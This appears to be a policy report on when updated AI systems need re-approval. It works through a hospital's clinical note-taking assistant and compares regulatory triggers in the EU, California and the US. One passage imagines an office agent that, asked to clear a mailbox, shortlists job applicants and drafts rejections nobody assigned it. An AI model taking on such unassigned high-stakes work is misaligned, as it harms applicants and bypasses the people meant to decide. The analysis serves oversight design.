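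Removing names wouldn't make the recordings anonymous, since a voice alone can identify someone. The vendor could avoid most of these problems by paying actors to perform scripted consultations, but the model might learn less about how sick people really speak.

### The result of each check

| Check | Summaries | Suggested diagnoses | Training on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device law | Covered, if they add nothing to the conversation | Needs re-approval: Class IIa certificate | Covered, but any retrained model needs new tests |
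| Contract | Covered with conditions: off until the hospital accepts | Covered with conditions: off until the hospital accepts, with terms on liability | Needs re-approval: the contract forbids it |
| Personal data | Covered with conditions: authorize the new company | Covered with conditions: revised assessment and new patient notice | Needs re-approval: new purpose |
| Security | Covered with conditions: transcripts go to a new company | Needs re-approval: access to test results | Needs re-approval: the vendor keeps copies |
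| **Overall** | **Covered with conditions** | **Needs re-approval** | **Needs re-approval** |
| Who decides | The hospital's clinical safety and security officers | The certification body, then the hospital's board | The hospital, then each patient |

The overall result for each column is the strictest one in it. A permissive contract can't replace a missing certificate, and a certificate wouldn't allow the assistant to read test results.

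The board doesn't need to examine every update, but it should decide whether the assistant may suggest diagnoses, because that changes what the hospital uses it for. The board will need advice from the clinical safety officer, the data protection officer and the Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for keeping patients' information confidential. The vendor can supply evidence but shouldn't take part in the decision.

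### What patients must be told

Clinicians have to tell patients about the assistant at the start of the appointment, and patients can refuse it. If a patient refuses, the clinician takes notes in the usual way.

NHS England offers sample wording for this conversation, which describes a tool that records the appointment, takes notes and makes no decisions about the patient's care. That description would still be accurate once the summaries were on. It would be incomplete once the tool suggested diagnoses, because a patient could reasonably conclude that the assistant only writes things down. The hospital could add: "The tool will also suggest possible causes of your symptoms for me to consider. I'll decide whether any of them are right, and you can ask me to turn this part off."

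To keep that promise, the hospital needs to be able to turn off the suggestions without turning off the notes. NHS England expects a hospital to be able to comply with a patient's specific objection where appropriate, and a patient may object to computer-generated diagnoses but accept computer-generated notes.

The sample wording also promises that the hospital will delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes. That would be untrue for any recording the vendor kept for training. To agree to this, a patient would have to know who wanted the recording, what the company would do with it, how long it would keep it, and whether it could remove the recording's influence from a model if the patient later changed their mind. Saying no should not affect the appointment.

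### How many patients could be affected

Assume that the hospital holds 1,200 consultations a day, that the assistant shows suggestions in 30% of them, and that 2% of those suggestions are seriously wrong:

1,200 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 7.2

About seven patients a day would have a seriously wrong suggestion on the screen, or 1,800 in a year of 250 working days. Fewer would come to harm, because clinicians would reject many of the suggestions. Wrong suggestions would affect the care of about two patients every three days if clinicians followed one in ten of them, and three or four patients a day if they followed half.

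The suggestions could also help patients. If 1% of them identified a serious condition that the clinician would otherwise have missed, and the clinician always acted on these, the feature would help 3.6 patients a day. If clinicians also followed half of the wrong suggestions, it would misdirect the care of as many patients as it helped. The hospital therefore needs to know how accurate the suggestions are and how clinicians respond to them.

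The FDA calls this problem automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. A doctor may follow a wrong suggestion, or fail to consider something because the software didn't mention it. The figure of seven a day leaves out the second kind of error. Some of the 840 patients a day who get no suggestion might have a condition that the doctor would have looked for more carefully without the software.

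The vendor may claim that fewer than 2% of the assistant's suggestions are seriously wrong. If the true rate were exactly 2%, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n independent cases would be 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 149. The hospital therefore needs 149 cases without a serious error to support the claim with 95% confidence. Only 30% of consultations produce suggestions, so collecting that many cases takes about 500 consultations. If the hospital decides in advance to allow one serious error, it needs 236 cases.

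Even a good product can easily fail the error-free test. A product with a true serious-error rate of 1%, half the claimed limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 cases without a serious error. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a rate just under 2% would still affect about seven patients a day. To support a claim that fewer than one patient a day is affected, the hospital would need about 1,080 error-free cases.

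The test cases should come from different patients and from all the clinics that will use the feature. A doctor who hasn't seen the assistant's suggestions should decide the correct diagnosis for each case. If the vendor changes the model, the hospital has to repeat the test.

### Refuse, disable, pilot or accept

The hospital can decide on each addition separately. On these facts, it should accept the summaries once it has met the conditions, keep the diagnoses disabled, and refuse the training request.

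Disabling the diagnostic suggestions only works if clinicians can't turn them back on. The hospital needs a lock that only its administrators control, and should check it after every update. It should also ask the vendor to confirm in writing that the note-taking functions will remain available separately. If the vendor won't, the hospital may have to refuse the whole update and look for another product, because the old version will eventually stop receiving security fixes.

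NHS England allows pilots of up to four months, but vendors must still follow the rules during that time, including certification. Until the vendor has its certificate, the hospital could try the feature on scripted consultations with actors. A formal clinical study of an uncertified device is a separate route with its own approvals.

Once the vendor has the certificate, a pilot in one clinic would make sense. Assume that the clinic holds 60 consultations a day for 80 working days. At the same rates, the assistant would produce 1,440 suggestions, about 29 of them seriously wrong. That is enough for a useful test, but it puts those 29 patients at risk. The hospital could reduce the risk by having clinicians write down their own diagnosis before they see the assistant's. It would also learn how often the suggestions changed a clinician's mind, and whether the change was for the better.

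The hospital should accept the suggested diagnoses for general use only if the pilot shows that they help more patients than they mislead. It should also count the time clinicians spend considering them. At 30 seconds per set of suggestions, 360 sets a day would take three hours, which might cancel out some of the time the summaries save.

The answer on training could change if the vendor asked for volunteers and gave them a separate consent form, or if it wanted to build a private model for this hospital alone. The private model would still need its own data protection review.

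The decision on summaries could also change, even if the software stayed the same. If the vendor started advertising summaries as a way to improve diagnosis, the MHRA's examples suggest that the summary function would become a medical device, and the hospital would have to stop using it until the vendor complied with device law. Whoever reads the release notes should therefore also read the vendor's advertising.

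## How regulators could decide which changes need re-approval

The hospital in the worked case could judge each update individually because it knew the product and had a baseline record. A regulator has to write one rule for thousands of products, most of which its staff will never see. The rule needs a trigger, meaning a fact about a change that requires the system to be re-approved.

### Six possible triggers

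| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a maker can game it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New purpose | A note-taker that starts suggesting diagnoses | A much stronger tool for the same job | Describe the original purpose very broadly | Little, if someone recorded the purpose |
| Effect on risk or compliance | Retraining that hurts one group of people | Harms that nobody thought to test for | Choose tests that the update will pass | A lot, because each change needs testing and expert judgment |
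| Computing power used | Large-scale retraining | New tools, instructions and settings | Add the same ability with a cheaper method | Very little, because makers already track it |
| Measured capability | A dangerous ability, however the system gained it | Abilities that have no test | Test with weak prompts or with tools switched off | Expensive tests that soon go out of date |
| Elapsed time | Slow drift over many updates | Harm between two reviews | Release the biggest change just after a review | A predictable amount, though many reviews will find nothing |
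| Maker's notice | Anything the maker considers important | Anything the maker considers routine | Call the change routine | Little for the maker, but someone has to read the notices |

Most approvals concern a system's purpose and risk, so re-approval triggers based on changes in either are the most accurate. Regulators use the other triggers mainly because they are easier to check.

Under a capability trigger, someone has to decide how much capability requires re-approval. EU law sets a relative standard by placing extra duties on providers of general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that this level isn't fixed. If regulators used the same standard for re-approval, an update that needed it in 2026 might not need it in 2027,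 just because rival models had caught up. A fixed level makes more sense for a dangerous ability, because a model that can break into a hospital's network doesn't become safe when its competitors can do it too.

If re-approval depends on the vendor reporting a change, the trigger is easier to abuse than any other, but random checks would help. Suppose vendors have to log every change, and a regulator examines a random one in ten of those they call routine. If a vendor mislabels 12 changes as routine in a year, the chance that the regulator examines at least one of them is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. With a large enough fine, that might deter most vendors.

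Regulators can also publish examples. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office draw up lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, written as much for engineers as for lawyers. A product team could check such a list in minutes. The lists would need regular updates, though, and a vendor might word its description of a new feature to match the examples that don't count.

### The EU's one-third threshold

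The clearest example of a computing trigger is in the same guidelines, which the European Commission issued in July 2025. The trigger helps determine when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version, with legal duties of its own. In principle, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). Because that is hard to judge, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

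For many language models, a company can estimate the computing power with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text.

Suppose a company takes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains the whole model further on 2 billion tokens of medical text.

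- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One-third threshold: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Modification: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) = 9.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

Since P is the same before and after, it cancels out, and the company would cross the threshold only by training on more than 5 trillion tokens, which is a third of the original amount and 2,500 times what it used. Far less text could teach the model a specialized medical skill.

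The formula measures only training, so it doesn't count new tools or instructions. If the company connects the model to a payment system or instructs it to rank patients by urgency, the model gains a capability, but D is zero and so is the result.

The rule can also produce other odd results. A company that can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took uses a default threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. That is roughly a seventh of the true threshold in the example, so a company could become a provider only because it didn't know the original model's computing power. Estimates may also be off by up to 30%, so a company that reports 2.0 × 10²³ operations might have used 2.6 × 10²³, which is over the example's threshold. A company that trains its model to imitate a stronger one, a technique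 called distillation, doesn't have to count the computing power that went into the stronger model.

The threshold also applies only when another company modifies the model. If the original provider keeps training its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, however much it changes. The provider must still keep its documentation current and, for models with systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

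In the threshold's defense, the Commission calls computing power an "imperfect proxy" and expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present. Companies also plan their computing budgets before training starts, so they can apply the threshold in advance, whereas nobody can measure a capability until it exists. The threshold only determines who has a model provider's duties, such as documentation. A company that turns a general model into a hiring tool can still become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it did no training. The threshold would do more harm if regulators used it to decide when an approved system needs re-approval.

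The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission can amend or withdraw them. As of April 2026, its web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentioned no revision, and CERRE still cited the July 2025 version in June. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, so a company near the threshold should check for a newer version.

### Systems that nobody assessed for a purpose

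A purpose trigger compares a system's new purpose with its old one, but general-purpose assistants usually have no old purpose to compare. CERRE describes a company that licenses a chat assistant for all its employees, including HR staff, who still rank job candidates by hand but use the assistant to summarize CVs. Some also ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. At a university, lecturers use a similar assistant to write exam questions and sample answers, then grade the students' work by hand.

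It is unclear whether either use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the employer or the university a provider under the AI Act. A low threshold could give thousands of ordinary organizations a provider's duties, which CERRE thinks would conflict with the Act's proportionate approach. If the threshold is high, a company could end up using AI, without a full assessment, in a way that would have required one if it had bought a tool for the job. A summary that leaves out a candidate's best work can keep that person from getting an interview, just as a low ranking can.

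Agents make this harder because an assistant that gains the ability to plan and use outside tools may start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it, as in CERRE's example above.

For example, a manager might ask the agent to clear the backlog in a shared mailbox that contains 200 job applications. The agent sorts them, draws up a shortlist and drafts the rejections. The vendor sold an office assistant and the manager wanted an empty mailbox, so neither decided to use AI for recruitment. Article 25(1)(c) gives the provider's duties to whoever changes a system's purpose, but it is hard to say that anyone did so here. CERRE considers the provision "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behavior.

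The other triggers don't solve the problem either. A trigger based on training compute would not have applied to the manager, who did no training, and an annual review might come months after the rejections went out. A capability trigger could have caught the vendor's earlier update, which added planning and tools, but it would also have applied to customers who only use the agent to book travel.

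CERRE recommends that the AI Office explain when the use of a general-purpose system brings it under the high-risk rules, including when staff gradually start using it that way. It also wants the AI Office to give guidance on how to divide responsibility between an agent's provider and the organization using it, but it doesn't propose answers to either question.

Regulators could require re-approval when someone connects an agent to a system such as the recruitment database, since that is a deliberate act that leaves a record. The organization could be responsible for the decision to connect it, and the provider for supplying a control that prevents the agent from ranking people until an administrator allows it. This rule alone would have missed the applications in the shared mailbox, so the agent would also need an instruction to stop and ask when it comes across this kind of work. Agents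 won't always recognize such work, but a rule that works most of the time is better than having nobody make the decision.

A similar drift can affect models that companies modify for their own use. These are generally exempt from the EU's duties for general-purpose models if the work is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. CERRE points out that a back-office model may gradually come to support a service for customers. The company could then lose the exemption without changing the model.

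### Rules for the most powerful models

California uses a form of maker's notice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a model first trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and then updated with another 0.6 × 10²⁵ would be covered.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report lists the model's intended uses, restrictions and types of output. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. According to the National Law Review, these duties are already in force.

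The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer has to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides what counts, and it risks a civil penalty if it doesn't comply with that framework. This is better than letting a company decide case by case, because the company commits itself in public before it knows which updates it will want to release. But the company can change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. That wording would let it loosen its definition, release an update without a report, and publish its reasons weeks later. Smaller frontier developers also have to report substantial modifications, but they don't have to publish a definition.

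The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is closer to a capability trigger. It is voluntary, and companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models. They have to update the report if a material change undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples of such changes include further training, access to additional tools, and more computing power when the model runs, so it covers changes that the one-third threshold misses. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the changed model.

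Neither set of rules requires permission for the release. Afterwards, though, the European Commission can evaluate a model, order a recall, or fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The US government's arrangement for early access to new models is harder to assess because the government has kept it secret. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalized the framework in August but hadn't released it by 10 September. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

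The executive order behind the framework is public. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order refers to models "under development" and "new AI models". It doesn't mention updates to models already on the market, so nobody outside the government and the companies involved can tell whether the framework covers them.

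Later events suggest that officials may stay involved after a model's release. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration reportedly approved a wider launch by 8 July. The name "5.6" suggests a revision of an existing model, although version numbers are a poor guide to how much has changed.

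Conner, who also wrote that earlier article, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system without clear rules, though the executive order says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. Either way, a developer can't check an update against a trigger it hasn't seen, so it has to ask the government. Secrecy makes the tests harder to game, but the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the kinds of change that require a test.

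Another approach is to regulate the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A regulator could then examine how a company manages all its changes, without deciding whether an update creates a new model. That could work well for a handful of large companies, but it wouldn't help a hospital determine whether a small vendor's referral tool still matches what the hospital approved.

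### Does re-approval delay safety fixes?

The main argument for strict triggers is that loose ones let the company that wants to release an update decide whether anyone else will examine it, often before anyone knows what the update does in practice. If the company decides wrongly, patients or job applicants bear most of the harm, and they may never find out what caused it.

The main objection to a strict trigger is that it also delays good updates. CERRE warns that companies may stop improving their systems "for fear of triggering a fresh round of compliance obligations". It gives no figures for how often this happens, but a vendor may well leave an adequate model alone if improving it means paying for a new assessment.

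The length of the review matters too, as the dispute over the American order showed. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called 90 days "more than an entire product cycle". If so, a developer could receive approval for a model it was about to replace.

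Whether a delay does more harm than good depends on how likely the update is to be faulty. Suppose a triage tool wrongly marks two urgent patients a day as routine, and the vendor has a fix. A review would take 30 days. The fix may contain a hidden fault that would raise the number to ten a day, and p is the probability of that fault. Assume that the review would always find it, and that the hospital would then keep the old version. Over 60 days, the expected number of wrongly sorted patients is:

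- Release at once: 600p
- Review first: 60 + 60p

The two are equal when p is 1/9, or about 11%. If the fix is less likely than that to be faulty, the review harms more patients than it protects.

**Fast routes for fixes** let a vendor release a repair first and justify it afterwards. The FDA and FedRAMP already allow this in some form for security patches or emergencies. A vendor might bundle a new feature with an urgent patch, so regulators could require the patch to be released separately. Customers would then get it immediately while the feature waits for approval. Regulators should also check some of these fixes later, because vendors may label other changes as safety fixes to release them sooner.

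**Pre-authorized changes**, such as those in the FDA's change control plans, avoid the delay because the regulator reviews them in advance. They suit retraining with a clear pass mark. They are much less useful for faults or new abilities that nobody predicted, and writing the plan may be too much work for a small vendor.

**Rollback** means restoring the previous version. Suppose the hospital in the triage example notices the fault after five days and switches back. A faulty fix then leads to 50 wrongly sorted patients in the first five days and 110 in the remaining 55 days, or 160 in total instead of 600. Releasing at once is now better unless the chance of a fault is above 60%. Fast rollback can therefore reduce harm more than a slow review, as long as someone is watching closely enough to notice the fault.

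But switching back to the old version doesn't recover a payment, make leaked records private again or reopen a job that has gone to someone else. The old version may also have the security hole the update was meant to close, or its underlying model may have been retired. Regulators could therefore require vendors to keep a working previous version for a set period and to show that they can restore it. Where the harm would be small and reversible, a tested rollback could justify releasing an update before it is reviewed. An update that gives an agent the power to spend money or delete records should wait for approval, even if the vendor can switch the agent off within minutes.
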